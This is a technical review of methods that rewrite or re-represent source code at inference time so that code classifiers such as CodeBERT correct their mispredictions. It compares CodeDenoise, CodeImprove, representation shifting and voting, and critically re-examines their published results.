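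Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights measure influence. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) shows that very different attention weights for the same text can produce essentially the same prediction. A survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), describes experiments in which setting the highest weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged. In those experiments, tokens with the highest weights generally had more influence than tokens with the lowest. But ranking by attention was not the best way to find the fewest tokens whose removal would change the label, which is very similar to the purpose of CodeDenoise's ranking.

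Averaging may add to the problem. GraphCodeBERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that compute separate sets of weights, so one score per token summarises many weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that averaging over heads has proved unreliable for language models. They instead learn how to use each head's weights by removing tokens and measuring the effect. Another option is to combine each attention weight with its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that weight. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith found this predicted the importance of words better than attention alone.

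One could also measure influence directly by renaming each identifier in turn and recording how far the probability of the current label falls. CodeDenoise's detector already runs the target model on copies with one name changed, so an engineer could make those copies cover every name once and reuse the results for the ranking. This would add little computation and wouldn't require attention weights. Tian and colleagues did not test this variant.

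### Choosing a new name

CodeDenoise proposes a replacement using a model trained to fill in missing names. It masks an identifier, and the model predicts a name from the rest of the program. CodeBERT can already do this because its original training included predicting masked tokens.

A name that looks natural in its context may still mislead the target model. For example, `a1_selection` is a plausible name for a loop counter in a sorting program, and a replacement model trained on ordinary code might suggest something similar. Tian and colleagues therefore train the replacement model further, using only programs from the target model's training set that the target model labels correctly, to teach it the names that occur in those programs. Each target model needs its own replacement model, which engineers can train before deployment.

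With this extra training, CodeDenoise corrected an average of 21.91% of mispredictions, compared with 15.50% when an ordinary CodeBERT proposed the names. The gain may not come only from training on programs for the same task, because the specially trained version also learned only from programs that the target model labelled correctly. Leaving out the mislabelled programs may change little, since target models usually make few errors on their own training data. Testing this would require training a third version on the whole training set.

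### The search

After ranking the names, CodeDenoise tries them in order:

1. Mask every occurrence of the next name on the list and ask the replacement model for a new one.
2. If the program already uses the proposed name, discard it and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, put the new name in every masked position and run the target model.
4. If the label has changed, stop and return the new label.
5. If the label is the same but its probability has fallen, keep the new name and continue from the renamed program. Otherwise, restore the old name.
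6. If no names are left, return the original label.

In the bubble sort example from Tian and colleagues, `a1_selection` had the highest attention score of any identifier in the program. The replacement model proposed `count`, the target model changed its label to "Bubble Sort", and the search ended after one replacement. Both the attention ranking and the proposed name mattered, since renaming other identifiers or using random names had failed.

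Step 5 allows several small changes to add up. Suppose a model labels a program "timeout" with a probability of 0.60. Renaming `n` to `size` lowers the probability to 0.48, so CodeDenoise keeps `size`. Renaming `flag` to `done` then raises it to 0.53, so CodeDenoise restores `flag`. If renaming `t` to `cases` changes the label to "wrong output", CodeDenoise gives that label as the final answer for the program, which now contains both `size` and `cases`.

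The search is greedy, so it accepts each improvement as it finds it and never reconsiders it. It also tries only one new name for each identifier. With the default settings, a flagged program with n identifiers therefore needs at most 2n + 1 runs of the target model, including one for the original program and n for detection. But the search misses any correction that needs the replacement model's second suggestion, or that needs two renames when the first, by itself, raises the probability of the old label.

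### How many errors it corrected

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on each of six datasets, producing 18 target models. Five of the datasets are for defect prediction and functionality classification. The sixth is for authorship attribution, identifying which of 66 programmers wrote a Python program. They ran every experiment five times and averaged the results.

On average, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of mispredictions and made 0.09% of correct predictions wrong, which raised accuracy by 2.04 percentage points. Processing an input took 0.48 seconds, and CodeDenoise changed an average of 1.58 names. The table gives averages over the three models for each dataset. The gains in the last column are calculated from the published accuracy, CSR and MCR of each model.

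| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy before | CSR | MCR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 66 | 81.1% | 31.6% | 0.00% | 5.8 |
| Defect prediction | 4 | 83.9% | 21.1% | 0.28% | 3.1 |
| Functionality, C | 104 | 98.4% | 17.4% | 0.05% | 0.2 |
| Functionality, C++ | 1,000 | 84.4% | 13.2% | 0.06% | 1.9 |
| Functionality, Python | 800 | 96.3% | 21.2% | 0.05% | 0.8 |
| Functionality, Java | 250 | 97.2% | 26.9% | 0.12% | 0.6 |

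The calculated gains average about 2.1 points, close to the published figure. Nearly half of the total gain comes from authorship attribution, which has only 132 test programs. Without it, the average is about 1.35 points. Results also vary between models on the same dataset. On the C++ programs, CodeDenoise corrected 20.19% of CodeBERT's errors but only 5.12% of GraphCodeBERT's, even though GraphCodeBERT made more errors.

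CodeDenoise's stopping rule is weak because it accepts any change of label as a correction. In a task with 1,000 labels, a misclassified program could move to any of 998 other wrong ones. On defect prediction, CodeDenoise corrected 40.67% of errors when given perfect detection, not far above the roughly 33% expected from picking one of the other three labels at random. The new labels may be more reliable than this comparison suggests, since programs whose label never changed count as failures.

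CodeDenoise corrected 13.2% of errors on the C++ dataset, where a random guess would almost never be right, so its renames do carry information there. A harder baseline to beat would be to give every flagged program the target model's second most probable label, which requires no renaming. When a model confuses two similar contest problems, the right one may well be ranked second. Tian and colleagues do not report how well this baseline would perform.

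### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each step contributes, Tian and colleagues replaced one at a time and kept the same detector:

| Version | CSR | MCR | Names changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeDenoise | 21.91% | 0.09% | 1.58 |
| Names to replace chosen at random | 14.65% | 0.41% | 3.79 |
| New names chosen at random | 10.84% | 0.52% | 3.27 |
| New names from ordinary CodeBERT | 15.50% | 0.34% | 2.27 |

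Choosing the new names at random halves the number of corrections, a larger loss than choosing at random which names to replace. The attention ranking is still useful, despite the doubts about whether attention explains a model's predictions. It doesn't have to identify the most influential name, as long as it tends to put misleading names near the top. The order matters because CodeDenoise stops when the label changes. If it replaces a harmless name first and the label changes to another wrong one, it never reaches the misleading name.

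The differences in MCR are harder to explain. Every version uses the same detector, so each should rewrite roughly the same programs among those the model had labelled correctly. Any change of label makes such a prediction wrong, whichever name caused it. A ranking that finds influential names should, if anything, spoil more of these predictions, but the random version spoiled over four times as many. Tian and colleagues explain why random choices correct fewer errors, but not why they spoil more correct predictions.

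### Comparison with fine-tuning

Tian and colleagues also compared CodeDenoise with further fine-tuning. They split each test set in half, fine-tuned the target model on one half using the correct labels, and evaluated both methods on the other half. CodeDenoise used no labels from the first half, but its replacement model relied on labels from the original training set.

On average, fine-tuning corrected 9.55% of mispredictions and made 0.40% of correct predictions wrong, while CodeDenoise corrected 22.39% and made 0.07% wrong. Average accuracy rose from 91.08% to 91.43% with fine-tuning and to 93.02% with CodeDenoise. The two methods were closest for CodeT5 on the Java programs, where fine-tuning corrected 26.83% of mispredictions and CodeDenoise corrected 27.80%.

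On code similar to the training data, CodeDenoise corrected errors that fine-tuning on a modest amount of additional labelled data did not. This doesn't show that renaming is generally better than fine-tuning, because the extra programs amounted to only 12% to 16% of the original training set and came from the same datasets. A model that has already learned from thousands of similar programs has little to gain from a few more. Fine-tuning is likely to help more when deployment code differs from training code, because the new examples then contain something the model has not seen.

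### Errors that renaming cannot reach

After detection, CodeDenoise needs the target model's attention weights and the probability the model assigns to its current label. Ranking names by the effect of renaming them would remove the need for attention weights, but step 5 of the search would still need probabilities.

Renaming also leaves a program's structure unchanged, and models can depend on that structure too. Rahman and colleagues inserted blocks of code that never run, containing calls to library functions that were common in the opposite class. On Devign, this lowered CodeBERT's F1 score from 0.61 to 0.52, the same drop as the most damaging renames caused, and UniXcoder's from 0.63 to 0.34. To correct such an error, a tool would have to remove the unused block, because if it renamed the library functions, the program would no longer call the right code.

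Other misleading features may be harder to list in advance. *UntrustVul* (2025) describes a system that looks for lines of code that influence a vulnerability detector but are unrelated to the vulnerability. Its developers inserted such lines as dead code when retraining models to ignore misleading features. This improved vulnerability detection by 3% on code from familiar projects and 45% on code from other projects, compared with retraining that targeted only variable and library function names. Names are therefore only part of what misleads these models, and may be a smaller part when the code comes from a new project.

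## Searching over structural rewrites

CodeImprove can rewrite a program's loops, branches and expressions as well as its names. Rathnasuriya and colleagues presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). Structural rewrites may correct model errors that renaming can't. But there are far more of them to search through, and it is easier to accidentally change what the program does.

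### The fifteen operators

CodeImprove builds its rewrites from 15 operators, each a rule for one kind of change. The table gives a short C example of each.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names | `int i;` | `int t;` |
| Loops | `for (i = 0; i < n; i++) s += i;` | `i = 0; while (i < n) { s += i; i++; }` |
| Loops | `while (t > 0) { f(); t--; }` | `for (; t > 0; t--) { f(); }` |
| Loops | `do { f(); } while (x);` | `f(); while (x) { f(); }` |
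| Branches | `if (a) f(); else if (b) g();` | `if (a) f(); else { if (b) g(); }` |
| Branches | `if (a) f(); else { if (b) g(); }` | `if (a) f(); else if (b) g();` |
| Branches | `switch (a) { case 1: f(); break; default: g(); }` | `if (a == 1) f(); else g();` |
| Expressions | `a < b` | `b > a` |
| Expressions | `i++;` | `i = i + 1;` |
| Expressions | `i += 1;` | `i = i + 1;` |
| Expressions | `0` | `8 - 8` |
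| Declarations | `int b = 0;` | `int b; b = 0;` |
| Unused code | `if (a) { f(); }` | `if (a) { f(); if (0) return 0; }` |
| Statement order | `a = b + 10; c = d + 10;` | `c = d + 10; a = b + 10;` |
| Deletions | `printf("trial"); // note` | (nothing) |

All the operators except renaming follow fixed templates. By design, an operator changes every place where it fits, so the one that converts `for` loops converts all of them. The search therefore only has to choose which operators to use, not where.

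To rename identifiers, CodeImprove masks each one in turn and records how far the target model's raw score for a label (the z in the softmax formula) falls. It treats the names with the largest falls as the most important, gets replacements from a RoBERTa model, and keeps the replacement with the highest raw score. Masking measures a name's influence more directly than CodeDenoise's attention weights do.

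The last step is puzzling because, in the notation of Rathnasuriya and colleagues, the raw score belongs to the label that the model currently predicts, so the chosen name would strengthen that prediction. CodeDenoise instead keeps names that weaken it. If the notation is accurate, CodeImprove's renaming operator will rarely correct a wrong label by itself.

### The genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, discards the weaker ones and makes new candidates from the rest. CodeImprove runs one for each flagged program:

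1. Apply each of the 15 operators separately to the program, which gives up to 15 candidates.
2. Compute the validity score of each candidate, which serves as its fitness.
3. Keep the better half of the candidates.
4. Apply a sequence of operators to each survivor and add the results to the population. By default, the sequence contains all 15 operators.
5. Apply one more operator, chosen at random, to each new candidate.
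6. Score the population again and pick the best candidate. If its score is above the threshold (0.3 for vulnerability detection, 0.2 for defect prediction), stop. Otherwise, return to step 1 with this candidate as the starting program, for at most three generations.
7. If the best score is above the threshold, give the target model's label for the rewritten program as the answer. If not, return the original program and its original label.

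Rathnasuriya and colleagues call step 4 crossover and step 5 mutation. Crossover normally combines parts of two parents, but here each new candidate has only one parent. Each generation also starts from a single program, so the method is closer to hill climbing with large steps than to a typical genetic algorithm.

This search produced the earlier example, in which a C program's validity score rose from 0.0221 to 0.7377 and CodeBERT's label changed from "no defect" to "wrong output", the correct one. The program reads several test cases. For each one, it finds the smallest of n numbers and raises it to the power n − 1. These are some of the lines that CodeImprove changed:

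```c
/* before */
int n, c = 1, i, min;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)

/* after */
int c; int n; int i; int min;
c = 1;
for (i = 0; n > i; i = i + 1)
```

These changes preserve the program's behaviour, but the loop that computes the printed answer is identical in both versions. It keeps its original `i++`, so the operators didn't change every place they could have. It is hard to see how splitting a declaration or reversing a comparison would make a wrong calculation easier to recognise. The label is correct, but the example gives no reason to think that the model found the defect.

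### Accuracy and cost

Rathnasuriya and colleagues compared CodeImprove with two simpler searches that use the same operators and score. Random search applies operators at random until it finds a better candidate. Hill climbing starts with one random rewrite and adds one operator at a time to improve the score. They also adapted InputReflector, a method for repairing inputs to image models, for the comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent.

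| Task and model | Before | InputReflector | Random search | Hill climbing | CodeImprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 62.74 | 62.48 | 64.86 | 63.79 | 71.52 |
| Vulnerability detection, RoBERTa | 61.56 | 62.48 | 63.57 | 62.70 | 68.81 |
| Vulnerability detection, GraphCodeBERT | 62.40 | 62.81 | 63.21 | 62.99 | 65.26 |
| Defect prediction, CodeBERT | 81.98 | 80.85 | 82.17 | 82.22 | 84.53 |
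| Defect prediction, RoBERTa | 80.02 | 79.73 | 80.95 | 80.54 | 82.91 |
| Defect prediction, GraphCodeBERT | 81.91 | 80.32 | 82.12 | 82.04 | 83.45 |

CodeImprove raised accuracy by 2.9 to 8.8 percentage points on vulnerability detection and by 1.5 to 2.9 on defect prediction, and it had the highest accuracy in all six cases. For CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, the paper gives a mis-correction rate of 2.6% in one table and 4.5% in another. The lower rate fits the published accuracy. Correcting 39.9% of the flagged mispredictions adds about 10.5 points, and making 2.6% of the correct predictions wrong removes about 1.6, for a net gain close to the reported 8.8. With a rate of 4.5%, the gain would be only about 7.6.

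InputReflector lowered accuracy in four of the six cases. The underlying idea, which *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (2021) applies to deployed neural networks, is to compare each new input with the training data. A Siamese network, which turns inputs into lists of numbers so that similar inputs end up close together, makes the comparison. It learns from groups of three inputs: an anchor, a similar input and a dissimilar one. Training pushes the dissimilar input away until

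distance(anchor, dissimilar) > distance(anchor, similar) + α,

where α is a fixed margin. In the version for code, a flagged program takes the label of the most similar training program.

This was not an ideal test of InputReflector. For images, the method trains on mildly and severely altered copies of the data, but program rewrites have no obvious severity scale, so Rathnasuriya and colleagues used only one altered set. They also point out that InputReflector looks for inputs unlike the training data, whereas the errors here are on code similar to it. Similar programs can also have different labels, since a one-character bug can change the label from "no defect" to "wrong output".

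Random search and hill climbing are more informative baselines, but CodeImprove had an advantage over them. Rathnasuriya and colleagues limited all the methods to 15 transformations per solution, but CodeImprove applies up to 15 to each of many candidates over as many as three generations. At the published speeds, its running time corresponds to roughly 70 to 120 transformations per program. The simpler searches stop as soon as they find a better candidate. Some of CodeImprove's lead may therefore come from trying more programs. A fairer test would let random search score as many candidates as CodeImprove.

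CodeImprove's lead on vulnerability detection owes little to long sequences of operators. When step 4 used only renaming and one random operator, CodeImprove corrected 37.6% of CodeBERT's flagged mispredictions, compared with 39.9% for the full sequence. The full sequence helped more on defect prediction, raising the figure from 26.1% to 32.8%.

CodeImprove took between 49.9 and 59.4 seconds to adapt one input on a server with older graphics cards, while CodeDenoise needed about half a second per input. CodeImprove adapts only the programs it flags, but on vulnerability detection with CodeBERT it flags about 35% of functions. Adapting the flagged functions in the 2,732-function test set one at a time would take over 13 hours. That speed may be acceptable for an overnight security scan, but not for a tool that responds while a programmer types.

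### Choosing the best of many scores

The validity score both guides the search and determines when it stops, so the search may find programs that happen to score well but that the target model labels no more reliably.

A threshold that works well for one score is too lenient when the search picks the highest of many. Suppose a rewritten program with a wrong label has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the search tries 15 of these candidates and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. With 45 candidates, it is about 90%. The real figures should be lower, because the candidates are all versions of the same program and their scores won't be independent.

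Some operators also produce code that hardly anyone would write. In examples on the CodeImprove project page, 100 becomes `509 - 409` and 999999 becomes `1000267 - 268`. The sub-models learned from ordinary programs, so there is less reason to trust their scores on such code. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) takes more care, checking that its 11 transformations don't make code less natural, as measured by how predictable the code is to a language model.

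The published results suggest that the search does more than find lucky scores, at least on vulnerability detection. With two labels, every change of label either corrects an error or creates one. If the search ignored whether a label was right, it should change correct and wrong labels at about the same rate. Dividing the mis-correction rate by the share of correct predictions flagged gives the rate for correct labels:

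| Vulnerability detection | Flagged wrong labels changed | Flagged correct labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 39.9% | 19% |
| RoBERTa | 36.2% | 13% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 23.1% | 15% |

Wrong labels were 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to change as correct ones. This is good evidence for the search if the validity score never used the correct label, but, as noted earlier, its published definition leaves that in doubt.

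CodeImprove did less well on defect prediction, where it corrected 27% to 33% of the flagged mispredictions but made 32% to 42% of the flagged correct predictions wrong. Accuracy still rose, mainly because the detector had flagged far more wrong predictions than correct ones.

The useful information may also come from the sub-models rather than the rewriting, because a rewrite can raise the validity score by bringing the target model's answer into line with theirs. If so, skipping the search and using the label best supported by the sub-models would take much less compute. Rathnasuriya and colleagues do not report this baseline. Another useful check would be to accept a rewritten program only if a second detector, such as CodeDenoise's renaming vote, also rates its new label as reliable.

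### Do the operators preserve behaviour?

Rathnasuriya and colleagues conclude from examples that the transformations preserve semantics. They show one rewritten program in the paper and 15 more on the project page, but they report no tests that run the original and rewritten programs on the same inputs.

Two of the 15 examples on the project page, as Rathnasuriya and colleagues describe them, change the program's behaviour. Both rewrite `while (t--)`, a loop that contest programs commonly use to work through t test cases. One changes the condition to `t = t - 1`, and the other uses that expression as the condition of a `for` loop.

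```c
while (t--)        /* starting from t = 3, runs 3 times */
while (t = t - 1)  /* starting from t = 3, runs 2 times */
```

The first version tests t and then subtracts 1. The second subtracts 1 and then tests the result, so the rewritten program skips the last test case. If t is 1, it processes none. In one of the two examples, this is the only change, and the project page counts the new label, "runtime error", as a successful correction. That label is correct for the original program, but if the original crashed only on the last test case, the rewritten program wouldn't crash.

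The operator is safe when `i++` or `t--` is a statement of its own. It goes wrong when the surrounding code uses the value of the expression. Several other operators need similar exceptions:

- **`for` to `while`.** The template puts the increment at the end of the loop body and has no rule for `continue`. As in the Java example earlier, `continue` would then skip the increment, and the loop might never end. In defect prediction, this could turn a working program into one that times out.
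- **`do` to `while`.** The template copies the loop body and places the copy before the loop. A `break` in the copy would no longer be inside that loop, so it would either fail to compile or leave the wrong loop.
- **`switch` to `if`.** The template has no `break` between cases. In C, execution would then continue from one case into the next, whereas an `if`/`else` chain runs only one branch.
- **Splitting declarations.** In C, `static int b = 0;` inside a function sets `b` to zero once, before the program starts. Splitting it into `static int b; b = 0;` resets `b` on every call.

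Reordering statements requires dependence analysis, which works out whether one statement affects another. For example, `a = b + 10;` and `b = d + 10;` can't be swapped, because the first uses the old value of `b`. CodeImprove's rule allows swaps only between statements with no such dependency, but dependencies can be hard to see in C. For instance, `*p = 5;` affects a later `c = d;` if `p` points to `d`, even though the two statements share no variable names. Function calls that change shared data cause the same difficulty.

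Deleting print statements is the riskiest operator on the list. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* includes deleting comments and statements that never run among the usual transformations. CodeImprove also deletes `printf` calls that do run, if they seem to print debugging messages. A contest site judges a program by everything it prints, so a forgotten debugging message is enough for a verdict of "wrong output". Removing the message could fix the program, and the correct label for the rewritten version would then be "no defect".

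In vulnerability detection, a print statement can itself be the flaw, so deleting it removes the vulnerability. For example, the call `printf(s)` is dangerous if an attacker controls `s`, because `printf` interprets certain character sequences in `s` as instructions.

The templates on the project page are simplified, and CodeImprove's code may handle some of these cases. But mistakes of this kind are common. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) found that 23 of 39 transformations from earlier papers changed what the code did.

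### Behaviour and the correct label

Input adaptation gives the rewritten program's label to the original program, so both need to have the same correct label. Even a perfect equivalence check would not ensure this for every task, because equivalent programs can have different correct labels.

Functionality labels are the least likely to change under a rewrite, because they depend on what a program computes. Defect labels also depend on running time, which most definitions of equivalence ignore. If a rewritten program produces the same output more slowly, its correct label could change from "no defect" to "timeout". CodeImprove's operators should have little effect on speed, but more extensive rewrites might have a larger one.

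Authorship labels depend on a programmer's choice of names, loops and layout. A thorough rewrite leaves the program working but removes the evidence of who wrote it. Hort and colleagues note that researchers have used semantics-preserving transformations to disguise authorship. CodeDenoise improved authorship attribution, but it made few renames, and they came from a model trained on programs by the same authors. Applying all 15 of CodeImprove's operators would be much more likely to erase an author's style.

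The same problem affects any task that judges style. Renaming changes the correct label for a model that checks naming conventions, and inserting `if (0) return 0;` changes it for a model that looks for unused code. Other rewrites change behaviour but not the label. Deleting a harmless message from a function with a buffer overflow changes the output, but the function is still vulnerable. An engineer should therefore choose operators separately for each task by asking whether they could change the correct label.

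### Checking rewrites by running them

Newer tools test each rewrite instead of assuming the operator is correct. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to invent transformations and write Python programs that carry them out. Its aim is the opposite of CodeImprove's, since it looks for equivalent programs that confuse a clone detector, a model that judges whether two programs do the same thing.

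For each transformation, the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes 20 implementations. Auto-SPT tries them on programs that come with unit tests and gives each implementation T the reward

R(T) = average of A(x, T(x)) × L(x, T(x)).

A is 1 if the rewritten program passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and L is the distance between the two programs according to the clone detector. A rewrite that breaks the program therefore scores 0. Auto-SPT searches over combinations of transformations. In each round, it applies every transformation to the best five programs so far, discards results that are invalid or fail their tests, and keeps the best five of the rest.

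Hooda and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 programs each transformation changed without causing a test to fail. Hand-written renaming code succeeded on 989, and the generated version on 760. The generated code for converting loops did better than the hand-written code, with 706 against 621. The 20 new transformations succeeded on between 11 and 840 programs. A low count can mean that a transformation rarely applies or that it often breaks programs. But almost every program has names to change, so the generated renaming code must have failed on over 200 programs that the hand-written code handled, and many of those failures could have gone unnoticed without the tests.

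An input adaptation system could use the same design, with the validity score in place of the clone detector's distance. It would need to compare each rewritten program's output with the original program's output, not with the right answer, because many of the programs it handles are defective. For defect prediction, it should also compare crashes and running times. These comparisons are practical for complete contest programs. A function from FFmpeg can't run alone, so an engineer would have to put the rewritten function back into the project, compile it and run the project's tests.

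Passing tests does not prove that a rewritten program is equivalent to the original, because tests cover only some inputs. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs either. Tests would probably catch the `t--` error, since most contest tests contain at least one case, but they could miss a change that matters only for unusual data. They also don't prevent validity scores that are high by chance, because an equivalent program can still get a high score with the wrong label.

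*SemRep* (2026) edits code, for example to make it faster, and uses program execution to guide its search. A language model proposes several versions of each program, and the system runs them and keeps those that do best on checks for equivalence and for the requested edit. Running a rewritten program doesn't reveal whether a classifier's label for it is right, so CodeImprove can use execution to reject bad rewrites but still needs an estimate, such as the validity score, to choose among the good ones.

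Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, use a language model to derive transformation operators from the official reference for the Rust programming language. A fixed list written for C would miss features particular to Rust, such as its rules on which part of a program owns a piece of memory. Their system, TRUST, uses these operators to test security analysers. It found 46 faults in six of them, and the developers have confirmed 17 of the faults.

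### Changing the representation instead of the text

Rathnasuriya and Yang propose changing the numbers that represent a flagged program inside the model, rather than the program's text. Their method moves this representation in the direction that raises the validity score, and limits the size of the move. They describe this in words, but it amounts to replacing the representation h with h + δ, where δ raises the score V and has length at most ε.

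Their preliminary results cover vulnerability detection with two models:

| Accuracy | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.36% | 62.99% |
| Rewriting the text | 71.52% | 65.26% |
| Shifting the representation | 76.75% | 68.32% |

Shifting the representation took 2 to 3 seconds per input, while rewriting the text took 50 to 59. Shifting can follow the score's gradient upwards, whereas a text search has to build and score one program after another.

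The starting accuracies are about 0.6 points higher than in the 2025 paper, although the results for text rewriting are identical to two decimal places. Rathnasuriya and Yang may have remeasured the starting accuracies and reused the earlier rewriting results. The difference is too small to explain the gain from shifting the representation, but it means the three rows may not come from the same run.

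A larger concern is that a shifted representation generally corresponds to no program, so no one can compile it, run it and compare its output with the original's, as they could with a rewritten program. Rathnasuriya and Yang state that output checks confirmed that both methods preserve behaviour. For the shift, such a check can't fail, because the program's text never changes. It doesn't test whether the new numbers still represent that program or have become closer to those of a program with a different correct label.

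Shifting representations also carries a greater risk of improving the score without improving the prediction. A shift can move a representation in any direction, while text rewrites can reach only certain points, and small shifts in well-chosen directions can often change a neural network's answer. Rathnasuriya and Yang report accuracy but not how many correct predictions the shift made wrong, so we can't tell from their results whether it changes wrong labels more often than correct ones.

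An engineer could set the bound ε by rewriting a sample of real programs with tested transformations and measuring how far apart the model's representations of equivalent versions typically are. Keeping the shift within that distance would rule out moves larger than any that an equivalent rewrite has been seen to cause, though it would not prove that the shifted representation still stands for the same program.

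## Voting over several rewritten versions

CodeDenoise and CodeImprove both search for one rewrite that leads the target model to the right label. A simpler method makes several equivalent versions of a program, runs the model on each and combines the answers. Image researchers call this test-time augmentation. It needs no search or misprediction detector, and its simplest form uses only the model's predicted labels.

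A majority vote picks the most common label. Averaging takes the mean probability of each label across versions and picks the label with the highest mean, so a high-confidence prediction counts for more than a low-confidence one. For example, a model might give three versions of a function probabilities of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.05 of being vulnerable. A majority vote gives "vulnerable", two to one, but the average is 0.37, so averaging gives "clean". An engineer can also use labelled examples to decide which kinds of rewrite to weight more heavily.

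### When a vote helps

Suppose there are two labels and the model is right about each version 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of five is right if at least three of the five answers are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. But if the model always gives all five versions the same label, the majority repeats that label and accuracy stays at 70%.

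Real programs fall somewhere in between, because some are harder for the model than others. If the model is right on 90% of the versions of an easy program and 40% of the versions of a hard one, and 60% of programs are easy, its average accuracy is still 70%. A vote over five versions is then right for 99% of the easy programs but only 32% of the hard ones, or 72% overall. Voting makes the model's usual answer for each program more likely, even when that answer is wrong.

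Rewrites may also be harder for the model than the original. If the model is right about 70% of originals but only 60% of rewrites, a majority vote over five independent rewrites is right 68% of the time, so using the original's label alone would be better.

Voting can work better with more labels, because the wrong votes may be split among them. If two versions get the right label and three get three different wrong ones, the right label wins. With two labels, as in vulnerability detection, all the wrong votes go to the same label.

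### Why rewrites fail together

All the votes come from the same model, so anything it failed to learn affects its vote on every version. The versions also share most of their text. For instance, each of CodeDenoise's default copies differs from the original in a single name. If a function's safety depends on code elsewhere in the project, rewriting the function does not give the model that code.

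In the extreme case, all the votes are on the same text. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) tested this by asking a language model whether two programs were equivalent, sampling five answers to each question and taking the majority. Accuracy did not improve significantly because the model usually gave the same answer all five times.

Rewrites vary more than repeated samples, but they can bias a model toward one kind of error. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports that on PrimeVul, another vulnerability dataset, transformations lowered a detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and raised its recall (the share of vulnerabilities it catches). The detector therefore raised more alarms, including more false ones. If several rewrites of a clean function cause false alarms, they can outvote a correct answer on the original.

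A model's votes on rewritten code are also often less accurate than its vote on the original. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four transformations, such as converting loops and reversing comparisons, to every function in a test set. Most of the models did worse on the rewritten functions.

### The majority vote in CodeDenoise

Tian and colleagues tested voting on defect prediction with their three models. When the detector flagged a program, they took the most common label among its renamed copies instead of searching for a better name. Voting corrected 1.47% of mispredictions and made 0.33% of correct predictions wrong, while the full procedure corrected 20.92% and made 0.28% wrong.

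The vote covered only flagged programs, but voting on every program would have given the same result, because the rewritten copies of an unflagged program already favour its original label. At the models' average accuracy of 83.9%, the vote raises accuracy by about 0.24 percentage points through corrections and lowers it by about 0.28 through new errors. The full procedure raises accuracy by about 3.1 points.

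The 1.47% is surprisingly low. The detector must have flagged at least the 20.92% of mispredictions that the full procedure corrected. In each of these cases, most copies agreed on a different label from the original, yet that label was right at most 7% of the time, far less often than a random choice among the other three labels. Random names may push many programs towards the same wrong label, but Tian and colleagues do not report which labels won the votes. They argue that a majority vote ignores information, such as the model's confidence, that their search can use.

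### A negative result on vulnerability detection

Hort and colleagues tested many more ways of combining answers, using the Devign functions. They first collected 28 papers that describe 94 transformations. Code was available for 19 of the papers, and seven of those covered C or C++. Excluding papers with only one transformation left 39 transformations from four papers.

They ran each transformation on Devign functions, read up to 20 of the results, and dropped the transformation if they found a change in meaning. This left 16 of the 39 transformations. One faulty transformation moved a variable's declaration inside a `for` loop even though a second loop also used the variable. Another renamed variables without accounting for assembly code inside C functions.

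A transformation counted as faulty if it went wrong even once, so these figures don't mean that 23 out of 39 rewritten functions were wrong. The check could also have missed some faults, since a transformation that breaks one function in 20 has about a 36% chance of passing 20 checks.

Hort and colleagues used VulBERTa and PLBART as target models, the only two on the benchmark's list whose developers had shared versions already fine-tuned on Devign. Each of the 2,732 test functions had 4 to 12 rewritten versions (6.3 on average), each made with a single transformation. They combined the answers by majority vote, by average probability and by weighted sums, with weights chosen to maximise accuracy on the validation set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

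| Rule | VulBERTa, original and rewrites | PLBART, original and rewrites | Both models, original only | Both models, original and rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, ties count as clean | 51.43 | 48.13 | 58.86 | 52.12 |
| Majority, ties count as vulnerable | 51.39 | 47.91 | 54.54 | 51.79 |
| Average probability | 52.49 | 50.84 | 62.52 | 52.12 |
| Weighted labels | 52.34 | 54.28 | 61.79 | 60.03 |
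| Weighted probabilities | 52.12 | 59.19 | 61.75 | 60.61 |

On the original functions, VulBERTa scored 64.71% and PLBART 61.79%. No combination beat VulBERTa alone, and the best one averaged the two models' probabilities without using rewrites. Adding rewrites made each model worse under every rule. With rewrites, VulBERTa scored below the roughly 54% that always answering "clean" would get.

The rewrites did so badly because they changed the model's label in 49% of cases. If right and wrong labels changed equally often, the model would be right on roughly half of the rewritten versions, however accurate it was on the originals. Combining many independent votes doesn't help if each is right only half the time.

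But 49% is hard to believe for these transformations. The four that apply to every function change only whitespace, comments and unused code, and most of the others rarely apply. In an experiment described earlier, replacing every identifier at random lowered CodeBERT's accuracy on the same dataset by only about six points. One would expect a rate near 50% from comparing the labels of unrelated functions.

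The results for the two-model vote also conflict with the models' individual accuracies. When the models agree, both tie rules return the shared answer. When they disagree, exactly one model is right, so exactly one tie rule is right. The two tie rules' accuracies should therefore have the same sum as the two models' accuracies, but the first sum is 113.40 and the second is 126.50. The lower sum would make sense if one model's labels were no better than guesses in this experiment, perhaps because the software had matched them to the wrong functions.

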